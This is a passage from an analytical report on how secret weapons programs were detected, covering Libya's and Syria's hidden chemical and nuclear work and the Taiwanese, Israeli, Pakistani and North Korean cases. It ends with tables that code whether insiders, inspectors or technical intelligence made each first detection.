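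It is also unclear where the weapons had been kept. By January 2012 they were at Ruwagha, the desert depot that held the declared stock. If they had always been there, inspectors had visited the depot for years without noticing them. But NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* refers to two other sites that Gaddafi had hidden. Army Recognition's *Chemical weapons and ammunition artillery shells containing mustard gas found in Libya* (2011) reported that in October 2011 a Libyan official told local media about nine tons of mustard shells in a warehouse in the southern town of Sabha. The new authorities may have moved the weapons to Ruwagha, though nobody has confirmed this.

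Gaddafi's government had concealed the stock for almost eight years after its 2004 declaration. The weapons were probably older than the declaration. Pfirter said that Libya's production had ended in the early 1990s, so outsiders may have missed them for about 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*, some American officials suspected that Iran had supplied the shells, but an Iranian official denied it.

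OPCW inspectors went to the sites that Libya had declared, and no member state demanded a challenge inspection anywhere else. A warehouse of chemical shells looks like any other warehouse from above, and the people who guarded the stock are not known to have told anyone abroad. Libya had disclosed its centrifuges in 2003 because American and British officers could prove that it was buying them, but for old shells in storage there were no current orders or shipments to trace. Libya had little reason to admit to a stock that others could not prove existed and had not asked about.

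The count lists the hidden stock, with high certainty, as a self-declaration by a successor government in 2011, nearly eight years after the false declaration. How the new authorities found the weapons is less certain. Fighters may have come across them while searching depots, or a former guard or officer may have revealed where they were.

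## Syria's reactor and its undeclared chemical weapons

Syria hid a nuclear reactor from the IAEA and part of its chemical arsenal from the OPCW. It built the reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert. American analysts found the building on satellite images but learned its purpose only in the spring of 2007, from photographs of the interior that Israeli agents reportedly stole. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, when it was almost ready to run. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and, like Libya, declared only some of its weapons. Inspectors soon doubted the declaration, but they did not find the undeclared bombs and rockets until May 2026, well over a year after President Bashar al-Assad lost power.

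### How Syria disguised the reactor

American officials briefed reporters on the reactor in April 2008. The transcript, FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium. Carbon dioxide gas cools the core, and graphite slows the neutrons enough for the reactor to run on natural uranium. Syria therefore did not need an enrichment plant, which it would also have had to hide.

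The main reactor hall had an outline similar to Yongbyon's. After finishing it, workers added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which left a plain, boxy building. It stood in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

A reactor also needs a lot of cooling water, so analysts look for the equipment that supplies it. At Al Kibar, pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank. The water would then have passed through heat exchangers inside the building and returned to the river through a separate pipeline. The building had no power lines, because the reactor was not meant to produce electricity, and no large ventilation system visible to satellites. Infrared sensors could not detect the reactor either, because it would give off heat only once it was running.

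American suspicions began in 2001, when US agencies obtained information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. The agencies went back through older reports that they had not understood at the time and concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they judged that it was probably nuclear, but they did not know where the work was being done.

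In 2005 intelligence analysts received indications of a joint project somewhere in Syria's Deir ez-Zor region. They searched images of the area and found a large unidentified building under construction. The outer walls and roof were already in place, and the only good older image showed much the same exterior. An official told reporters that it was "hard to figure out looking at that building what its purpose is".

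### The photographs from inside

In the spring of 2007 the Americans acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the reactor building, at different stages of construction. They showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, in a pattern that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon. Some showed the building before it had its false walls.

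Analysts then checked that the photographs came from Al Kibar by matching windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite images. In one case they worked from a crawlspace to a wall, then to a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same duct coming out of the same window in an overhead image. Curveball's account of Iraq's mobile laboratories had failed a similar check.

The officials said they had learned from earlier experience to separate evidence from assessment. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but at the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program. They could think of no other use for the plutonium, but had found no plant to extract it and no work on a bomb.

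They refused to say where the photographs had come from. Journalists have since given several accounts, most of which involve an Israeli theft. The best known is by David Makovsky, who wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that Mossad agents had broken into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007, while he was at an IAEA meeting. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which summarizes Makovsky's article, the agents copied material from Othman's computer in less than an hour, and the head of Mossad took it to Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 8 March. Ynetnews reports that the agents obtained about three dozen color photographs, some of which showed North Korean workers.

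*The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) adds that Israeli military intelligence had told Mossad of its suspicions in mid-2006. Othman was therefore a deliberate target, and Israel already had some reason to think Syria was hiding nuclear work.

Other accounts describe a laptop in a London hotel. Graham Cluley's *Mossad hacked Syrian laptop before bombing nuclear facility* quotes the German magazine Der Spiegel, which reported that a Syrian official left the computer in his room and Israeli agents installed spyware on it. The hard drive held construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. Der Spiegel dates this to about a year before the strike, but a 2012 book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal dates it to July 2007. Olmert and the Americans already had photographs from inside the building by then, so if the July date is right, the laptop was not the decisive source.

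The two stories may describe separate operations, or one operation whose details changed in the retelling. A different article in Ynetnews credits the laptop with first exposing the program, but also describes it as complementing other intelligence from 2006 and 2007. Israel did not formally take responsibility for the strike until 21 March 2018, according to *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. The page still says that Mossad "reportedly" carried out the laptop theft.

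A remark in August 2026 made the source less certain. Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence in 2007, told the broadcaster Al Sharq that in 2006 Israel had known perhaps "5 or 6 out of 100" of what there was to know. Al Majalla reports that Israel then carried out "an operation with a Syrian scientist" and obtained images from inside the reactor. Yadlin may have meant the theft from Othman, who was a physicist, but "with" could also mean that a scientist cooperated.

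Ali Reza Asgari, a former Iranian deputy defense minister, is another possible source. He disappeared in Istanbul in early 2007, and press reports claimed that he defected and told Western intelligence about the Syrian project. He could have helped explain the building, but American analysts were searching the right region two years before he vanished. It is also unclear whether he had any inside knowledge of the reactor. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Iran paid for it, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what its money was for.

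### Do stolen files count as human intelligence?

Intelligence agencies usually class a burglary by their officers as a human operation, because people carry it out. A tally of human and technical discoveries would therefore count Al Kibar as a human one. Copying the same photographs from a hard drive over the internet would probably count as technical.

The count lists the case under stolen documents, with medium certainty. If the Vienna story is right, neither Othman nor whoever took the photographs, presumably to record the work, chose to reveal anything. The classification would change if another account proved correct.

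| Possible first source | How it would count | Date | Lag from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that Israel copied without the owner's knowledge | Stolen documents, not an insider | Late 2006 or early 2007 | 5 to 6 years |
| A Syrian scientist who cooperated with Israel | Recruited agent, an insider on the broad definition only | 2006 or 2007 | 5 to 6 years |
| Asgari, if he had authorized access and came forward unrecruited | Volunteer insider | 2007 | About 6 years |
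| Satellite images of the unexplained building | Technical intelligence | 2005 or 2006 | 4 to 5 years |

The last row requires a looser standard than the count uses elsewhere. Analysts had found the correct building but could not tell what it was, as with the suspected Soviet biological plants in the 1970s. They had better grounds for suspicion in Syria, because they knew that North Korean nuclear specialists were involved in a project nearby. The source of the 2005 information that sent them to Deir ez-Zor is not public. If it was a person in the program, an insider provided the cue, even though stolen photographs provided the first specific evidence.

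The lag is about ten years, measured from the start of the North Korean cooperation in 1997. The timing of the discovery mattered more than the length of the lag. The last visible construction, a pipeline and pump house, ended in early August 2007. The Americans thought that the reactor could start at any time after that, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Israel bombed it a month after the construction ended.

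Syrian security measures may explain why so few people could have revealed the reactor. Mohammed Suleiman, the general who reportedly ran the project, distrusted electronic communications and had motorcycle couriers carry messages in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a military research body, told Al Sharq in 2026 that staff sent to the site learned nothing beyond their own specialty. These precautions would have hindered eavesdroppers and most potential whistleblowers, but they did not protect photographs on a computer that an official kept abroad.

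The United States did not brief the public on the reactor until April 2008, about a year after its detection. It had briefed 22 members of Congress by October 2007 but otherwise kept quiet for seven months after the strike, because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. The public briefing also served a purpose in Washington's talks with North Korea.

### From uranium particles to 73 tonnes of metal

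Syria tried to remove the evidence before inspectors could see it. Workers covered the wreck with tarpaulins, blew up what remained on 10 October 2007, buried the debris and put a new building on top. The demolition helped analysts studying overhead imagery, because it briefly exposed heavy concrete structures where the photographs had led them to expect a reactor vessel and heat exchangers.

The Assad government let the IAEA inspect the site once, in 2008. Samples contained uranium particles. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency found that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. Othman publicly rejected this finding in February 2009 and denied that inspectors had found graphite.

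In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to Report's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel*. That same year, the agency's board found Syria in breach of its inspection agreement. But Syria would not cooperate, so inspectors could not establish the purpose of three other sites they thought were connected to the reactor. The investigation then made little visible progress for more than a decade.

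Inspectors sampled those three sites in 2024, shortly before Assad fell. In September 2025 the IAEA reported finding natural uranium particles produced by human activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Al Majalla reports that the particles came from one of the sites and that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Syria's new authorities said they had no information to explain the particles but gave the agency further access.

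The decisive evidence came in the summer of 2026, when excavation at Al Kibar uncovered the buried cooling structures. Inspectors who visited on 29 August confirmed that these were consistent with a reactor. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) reports the IAEA's findings that one related site was connected with converting uranium or making fuel and that two others had stored construction material. Syria had also planned to use one of the storage sites for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

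On 17 July, Syria had told the agency about another undeclared site, where inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026).

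In 2008 reporters asked American officials where Syria would get its uranium and how it would extract plutonium. The officials had no answer they could share about the uranium and had found no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar. The 2026 findings show that Syria had a fuel plant and a large stock of fuel, neither of which foreign intelligence had apparently located when it exposed the reactor.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds 'tons' of nuclear material in Syria* reported that Syria's foreign minister said his government had declared the uranium "of our own free will", but his account is probably incomplete. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Israel had been watching a store of nuclear material, known as "Site 99", for two years. Israeli forces had bombed its entrances soon after Assad's fall to keep people out. When American officials raised the site with Damascus, the Syrians said they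 had not known it contained nuclear material.

Site 99 is very likely the place that Syria reported in July. Axios dates an agreement between Syria and the IAEA to about the same week, and both accounts mention leftovers from the reactor project. But an American official told Axios that the store held yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, while inspectors found metal. The officials may have simplified the description, or known where the material was but not exactly what it was.

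If the sites are the same, an outside government found the fuel before it was declared, and the declaration came under pressure that included an Israeli threat to bomb the site again. How Israel learned of it is not public. The count excludes the fuel because nobody has established when Syria made it or when Israel first had specific evidence of it.

The new government has supplied the accounting reports and design information that Assad withheld. The European Union also wants the government to adopt the Additional Protocol, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). The protocol would still bind a future government that might be less willing to invite inspectors.

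### The chemical declaration of 2013

Foreign governments had long believed that Syria had chemical weapons. In July 2012 a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman all but confirmed it by saying that the country would use such weapons only against foreign attackers. Joby Warrick's book *Red Line* describes one insider, a Syrian chemist who passed secrets about the program to the CIA for years before his government executed him. It is not clear whether he supplied the first specific evidence or added to what other sources had provided, so the count leaves out the original arsenal and covers only what Syria withheld after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

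Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because of an attack rather than a discovery. In August 2013, its forces used sarin against opponents and civilians near Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan that required Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*.

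Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern affairs. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW verified that Syria had dismantled the declared production plants. Inspectors had verified only what Syria had told them about, although some people took the removal and dismantling to mean that the weapons were gone. Syria later acknowledged that its declaration was incomplete.

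The OPCW has been unable since 2014 to confirm that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was accurate and complete, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May 2015 Reuters quoted diplomats who said that samples inspectors had taken from a military research site the previous winter contained traces linked to sarin and VX that Syria had not explained. The traces did not show how much of the chemicals there had been or where the rest went, so Syria could offer one explanation after another.

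Later attacks provided more evidence. Investigators found that Syrian jets dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun that April, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Syria must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. But inspectors still could not tell from the attacks which sites to search.

The count therefore lists inspection as the first source for the undeclared chemical work, with medium certainty, and dates the discovery to the winter of 2014 to 2015, a little over a year after Syria's declaration. Inspection worked much better here than in Libya, where inspectors visited declared sites for years without exposing the hidden stock. Syria's recent use of chemical weapons gave the OPCW a reason to keep asking questions, whereas Libya seemed to have made a fresh start. But detecting Syria's concealment did not force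 it to hand over the weapons.

### What inspectors have seen since 2025

The change of government opened the country to inspectors. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reported in January that Syria had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have played a part in the chemical program. Inspectors had by then visited 19 sites, only four of which Syria had previously declared. The OPCW plans to visit all the suspected sites when security permits, and some will probably turn out to be unrelated to the program.

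Samples again provided early results. In 2025 the UN reported evidence of nerve agents from one site (*Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*). Documents have become a much larger source. By 10 March 2026 inspectors had collected more than 6,000, according to Rev's transcript of a UN briefing, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). In June, Syria's representative told the Council that his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages and facilitated 32 visits to suspected sites.

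In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several locations, according to an OPCW report quoted by the Associated Press (2026). Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs and 25 ground-to-ground munitions, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs were the same kind used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were the type used in the 2013 attack near Damascus.

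Russia, which had long backed Assad, told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself and that others should examine the finds carefully. Syria's new rulers benefit from evidence against his government, but they must now also declare and destroy the weapons under international supervision. OPCW inspectors have also seen the munitions themselves instead of relying on Syria's description.

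Former program staff have helped, but mostly after it was no longer dangerous to speak. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that interviews with former chemical weapons experts further supported the organization's conclusion that Assad's declaration was incomplete. During the same period, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations and took 15 samples at three of them. The interviews will also help determine what happened at each site, which chemical traces alone may not show.

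These experts do not count as insider sources under the coding rule because they spoke with their government's permission, like the South African staff in 1993. Their information also came after the OPCW had detected the deception. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reported that Syrian authorities have detained 18 suspects, including technical officials and former major generals. Some of them may know where other weapons are, but nobody has said publicly whether any led searchers to the bombs found in May.

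If the munitions were counted as a separate secret, their disclosure would be credited to a successor government, with confirmation by inspectors and a lag of more than 12 years. The people who stored and guarded them would have known of them for much of that time, but none is known to have revealed their location to an outside government while Assad ruled.

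## Four further programs in Taiwan, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

Discussions of secret weapons programs usually draw on South Africa, the Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. These famous cases may overstate the role of insiders, because defectors make better stories than supply audits. Taiwan, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also hid nuclear work, and applying the same coding rule to them gives a partial check, since they are well known too. Taiwan is the only one of the four where an insider made the first detection, and the CIA had recruited him.

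### The CIA's agent in Taiwan

Robert Farley's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) traces Taiwan's interest in nuclear weapons to an acute sense of vulnerability. In 1967 its defense ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium for a bomb. Ta-you Wu, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, talked him out of that plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor. Wu may have held the program back, but he does not appear in a count of detections because he spoke to his own president, not a foreign government.

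The work continued in other forms. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan ran its small nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years, the Taipei Times (1999) reported. Under foreign pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not extract plutonium from spent fuel, but Taiwan did not keep the promise.

In the early 1980s the CIA recruited Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the institute responsible for the weapons program, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. Chang has said he already had doubts about the work. In 2017 he told an audience that he had worried about "ambitious politicians" of any party, including military strongmen, the Taipei Times (2017) reported.

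The CIA took Chang, his wife and their three children to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and ABC17 News reports that the Reagan administration used the opportunity to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. The public learned of Chang's disappearance in March, when Taiwan's defense minister disclosed a warrant for his arrest (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1988). Ten days later the Los Angeles Times relayed a report that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant for extracting plutonium, and that Washington had learned of the plant from Chang. Taiwan's research reactor shut down that year, and the United States and the IAEA had the weapons facilities dismantled.

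Chang gets credit for revealing the plant, but the Americans had suspected Taiwan's nuclear ambitions for years before they recruited him. His evidence was unusually effective because it reached the United States, on which Taiwan depended for its security.

### How Washington learned about Dimona

In October 1957, Israel signed a secret agreement with France for a large plutonium-producing reactor, and in early 1958 it began construction near Dimona in the Negev Desert. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, and Israel hid the project mainly from the United States, which might have pressed France to abandon it.

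The earliest declassified American reference to Israel's secret reactor comes from a chance conversation. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), an employee of an American company told US diplomats in late July 1960 that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. His company had installed a small research reactor elsewhere in Israel, and he had heard about the larger one from the director of an Israeli oil company.

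In September the American ambassador flew near the site by helicopter, and someone in his party asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, improvised, saying it was a textile plant. American and British military attachés later took photographs that clearly showed a reactor dome.

Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, provided more evidence that November. While in Israel to advise its atomic energy commission on training, he noticed that the country was training many more people than its declared projects needed. His hosts had clearly been told what they could discuss, and one of them distressed Gomberg's guide by mentioning that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg concluded that the reactor could produce plutonium for weapons, and the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* describes his testimony as the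 final "proof". On 8 December an American intelligence estimate judged that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site.

None of these people counts as an insider. The oil executive had no known role in the project, Gomberg worked out the secret from what others let slip, and the person who mentioned plutonium presumably did not mean to inform Washington.

Aerial photography may have revealed Israel's Dimona site first. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavations in 1958 and that analysts judged the site "probably" nuclear. He said his superior showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. Cohen and Burr caution that government records do not yet support such recollections. The count therefore dates the discovery to 1960 and credits people without authorized access. If Brugioni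 was right, technical intelligence revealed Dimona within months, but an insider was not first in either version.

The Americans had also missed several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor", and they assumed he meant the small American one. In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need, but his report did not reach the CIA. That summer, intelligence officials discounted a report about the site because other claims in it were demonstrably false. An official review in January 1961 concluded that the Americans could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier.

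Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found a December 1960 report that correctly stated that Dimona would include a plutonium extraction plant, but later American assessments treated the question as open for most of the decade. American inspectors who visited in 1964 judged the site's current purpose to be peaceful, according to Haaretz.

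In February 1967 the American ambassador relayed claims from two Israeli sources that Israel could be much closer to a weapon than Washington thought (Cohen, 2025, *Of Centrifuges and Subterfuges*). Other officials wrote that Israel might be able to assemble a bomb within six to eight weeks, but a document in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1967) shows that the State Department viewed the reports cautiously. The two sources may have been insiders, but no public evidence shows what access they had.

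### What Mordechai Vanunu added in 1986

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician in Machon 2, an underground plant at Dimona. He smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs. Israel laid him off in November 1985, and the following year he took his story to a British newspaper.

The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) appeared on 5 October, after reporters had questioned Vanunu for four weeks. They asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, to interview him and look for scientific mistakes. Barnaby found the testimony "totally convincing", partly because the flow rates Vanunu gave for material in the plant matched the amount of plutonium he described. No one examined Curveball, the source behind the false reports of Iraqi mobile laboratories, in this way before the 2003 war.

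Vanunu's figures implied that the plant made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The newspaper's experts calculated that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 weapons, ten times the previous estimate. At ten bombs a year, that would take 10 to 20 years, so the calculation depends heavily on how long the plant had run at the rate he saw, and he could not have observed its first decade. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Francis Perrin, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, later confirmed that the French had planned Dimona for weapons from the start, with an underground plant to extract plutonium.

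Mossad agents kidnapped Vanunu, and Israel tried and imprisoned him. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* observed that his disclosures were not entirely new but, unlike earlier ones, came from an identifiable person. American intelligence had detected Dimona 26 years earlier, so he does not count as the first source. However, he could describe the inside of a buried factory, which neither spy satellites nor the inspections of the 1960s had revealed.

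### Whom Frits Veerman warned about A. Q. Khan

Khan took centrifuge technology from the Netherlands before he sold centrifuges to Libya. He worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering firm involved in the Dutch centrifuge project, and Frits Veerman was a technical photographer there. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into whether the government had harmed Veerman, established most of what he did next.

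| Date | Whom Veerman told | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A secretary at FDO's parent company, in two anonymous calls | He saw no action; it is unclear whether he named Khan |
| 1976 | His supervisor, in cautious and general terms, because the supervisor got on well with Khan | No recorded action |
| September 1976 | The parent company's management, with an officer of the Dutch security service present | Khan had already left the country |
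| Mid-1977 | FDO's management, to whom he showed a letter from Khan requesting photographs of secret items | By Veerman's account, a director suggested burning it |
| July and August 1979 | The security service, to which he gave Khan's letters and a tape recording | Further inquiries into Khan |

FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman in October 1977, supposedly for lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. In 2020 the Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded that his warnings had probably contributed to his dismissal. The minister wrote to parliament that Veerman had done his civic duty and deserved appreciation, but found no evidence that the government had harmed him (Dutch Ministry of the Interior, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022).

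Veerman's later accounts are less reliable than the core of his story. He estimated that the security service and police had questioned him about 30 times, but the service's files record four conversations, three with the service and one with the police. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) says the authorities arrested him and interrogated him for three days. The ministry found only a summons to testify as a witness on one day in 1983, but the court file on Khan has disappeared, so nobody can check what happened at that hearing.

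It is also doubtful that Veerman could have stopped Khan. By the time he described his suspicions in detail, Khan had been gone for about nine months. The anonymous calls came in time but may have been too vague to act on.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, claimed that the authorities already knew. According to Dawn, he said that he had received information that year about Khan stealing secrets, and that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. But Lubbers was speaking 30 years later, and his claim fits poorly with American records. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* shows that the CIA did not realize until 1978 how quickly Pakistan was moving.

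### The inverters that Pakistan bought in Britain

Pakistan's purchases revealed its enrichment program. Centrifuges spin so fast that their motors need electricity at a much higher frequency than the grid supplies, so they run on inverters, which raise the frequency. In 1977 British authorities discovered that Pakistan had bought inverters from Emerson Electric, an American company with operations in Britain, and was trying to buy more, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023).

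Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament, warned the trade department that the inverters might be for a nuclear program. Emerson refused to give up a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, and officials had to work out whether export controls covered them (Nonpro Archive, *Page 130 from FCO 372113*, 2023). According to a West German document published by the National Security Archive, Pakistan's commercial mission in Brussels, later in Bonn, had tried to buy large quantities of equipment for an enrichment plant.

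Britain approached other governments in November 1978. The Wilson Center judges this too little, too late, and quotes a CIA warning from December 1978 that Pakistan "may succeed in acquiring the main missing components". German television exposed Khan's spying in 1979. Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, dates the discovery of the program to that year, probably because the purchases and the theft were only then understood to be connected.

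Other insiders may have helped. The New York Times reported in 1979 that a Dutch engineer had shared information about Pakistan's program at an IAEA conference, and someone at a supplier may have tipped off Allaun. Neither possibility has enough support to change the coding.

Veerman qualifies as a volunteer insider at a supplier because Dutch investigators later examined whether FDO had sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request. In September 1976 he gave the security service evidence that a Pakistani engineer wanted secret drawings, but not that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. His warning therefore counts as a cue, and purchase records count as the source of the first detection. This is a close call, and a slightly looser standard would make Pakistan a case in which a volunteer insider came first, within about a year.

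### North Korea's plutonium and an empty tunnel

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took swabs at the declared plant. Plutonium slowly produces americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The particles on the swabs indicated several separations over about three years.

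American satellites had photographed two sites that might hold the missing waste, and the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors were the first to detect that North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not establish how much plutonium it had hidden.

Satellite images then led to a false alarm. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium program in exchange for aid. In 1998 American analysts saw a large underground site under construction at Kumchang-ri. The unit digging it had also built tunnels at North Korea's main nuclear center, and some analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it might be a secret reactor and reprocessing plant. Someone leaked this to The New York Times before the intelligence agencies had agreed. When an American team visited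 in 1999, it found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for either purpose. Lewis argues that the months spent on the site contributed to the Clinton administration's failure to reach a separate agreement on missiles.

Lewis contrasts this with a claim by the Iranian exile group NCRI in 2014 that Iran had an enrichment plant beneath a company that made identity documents. Free satellite images showed no sign of excavation. Data embedded in the group's photograph of a supposed radiation door showed that it was taken at a factory elsewhere. Lewis also found a foreign contractor who had visited the company and posted his route on a public mapping site. The claim stopped drawing attention almost at once. Outsiders can now test some false reports this way, but they will rarely find routes posted by foreign contractors at North Korean military sites.

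North Korea revealed its next major secret itself. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges. The United States had accused the country of secret enrichment since 2002, so the new information from the visit was that it had a working plant. The count lists the plant as a self-declaration, but with low certainty because foreign intelligence may already have known about it.

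No insider is publicly known to have been the first to reveal the program in any of these episodes. The National Academies note that even North Korea has had high-level defectors, but a senior official may know nothing about a particular plant. Nuclear staff probably have far less chance to leave than diplomats, and anyone who escapes may leave relatives behind for the state to punish. A technician at Yongbyon could not telephone a company in Amsterdam, as Veerman could, or travel abroad after losing his job, as Vanunu could. Intelligence services may also have had agents there whom they still protect.

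### Early warnings and detailed ones

| Hidden activity | Start | First detection | First source | Lag | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's secret plutonium plant | After the 1976 promise | By January 1988 | Recruited agent | At most 11 years | Medium |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | People without authorized access | About 2 years | Medium |
| Pakistan's enrichment program | About 1975 | 1977 to 1978 | Purchase records | 2 to 3 years | Low |
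| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | Inspection | About 3 years | High |
| North Korea's enrichment hall | About 2009 | 2010 | Self-declaration | About 1 year | Low |

Neither of the two known volunteers, Veerman and Vanunu, was the first to reveal a program. Veerman spoke early, but he had seen only a colleague's odd requests, which his employer and the security service could easily dismiss. Vanunu had photographs and production figures that persuaded weapons designers, but he had needed years inside the plant to learn what he knew, and other governments had found the plant long before he spoke. North Korea's staff may have had the knowledge and the motive but no safe way to tell anyone. Chang's reports were timely and well informed, largely because the CIA had kept him in place for years and could get his family out.

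## What share of first detections insiders supplied, and how early

Insiders were the first to reveal 6 of 21 hidden activities in the ten countries, or 29 percent. Volunteers revealed three of these, or 14 percent of the total, and the activities they exposed had typically been running for 16 years. Insiders recruited by intelligence services revealed the other three. These figures are rough because there are few cases and governments still conceal how they learned of many of them.

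### The 21 discoveries

The table applies the coding rule to each hidden activity, in order of detection.

| Hidden activity | Start | First detection | First source | Confirmation | Public disclosure | Lag in years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | People without authorized access | Ground photographs and a visiting engineer | 1960 | 2 | Medium |
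| South Africa's Vastrap test site | 1974 | 1977 | Mixed: Soviet satellite or recruited agent | American satellite | 1977 | 3 | Low |
| Pakistan's enrichment program | About 1975 | 1977–78 | Purchase records, after a volunteer insider's cue | Inquiries into purchases and stolen designs | 1979 | 2–3 | Low |
| Soviet anthrax work at Sverdlovsk | 1975 | 1980 | Emigres and doctors without access | Satellite images and intercepts | 1979–80 | 5 | Medium |
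| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | About 1980 | 1983 | Technical intelligence | Visit by American congressmen | 1983 | 3–4 | High |
| Libya's Rabta chemical plant | 1984 | 1987 | Unknown | Satellite images | 1987 | 2–3 | Low |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant | After 1976 | By January 1988 | Recruited agent | American and IAEA access | 1988 | At most 11 | Medium |
| Soviet Biopreparat network | 1973 | 1989 | Volunteer insider | Visits, then Russia's admission | 1992 | 16 | Medium |
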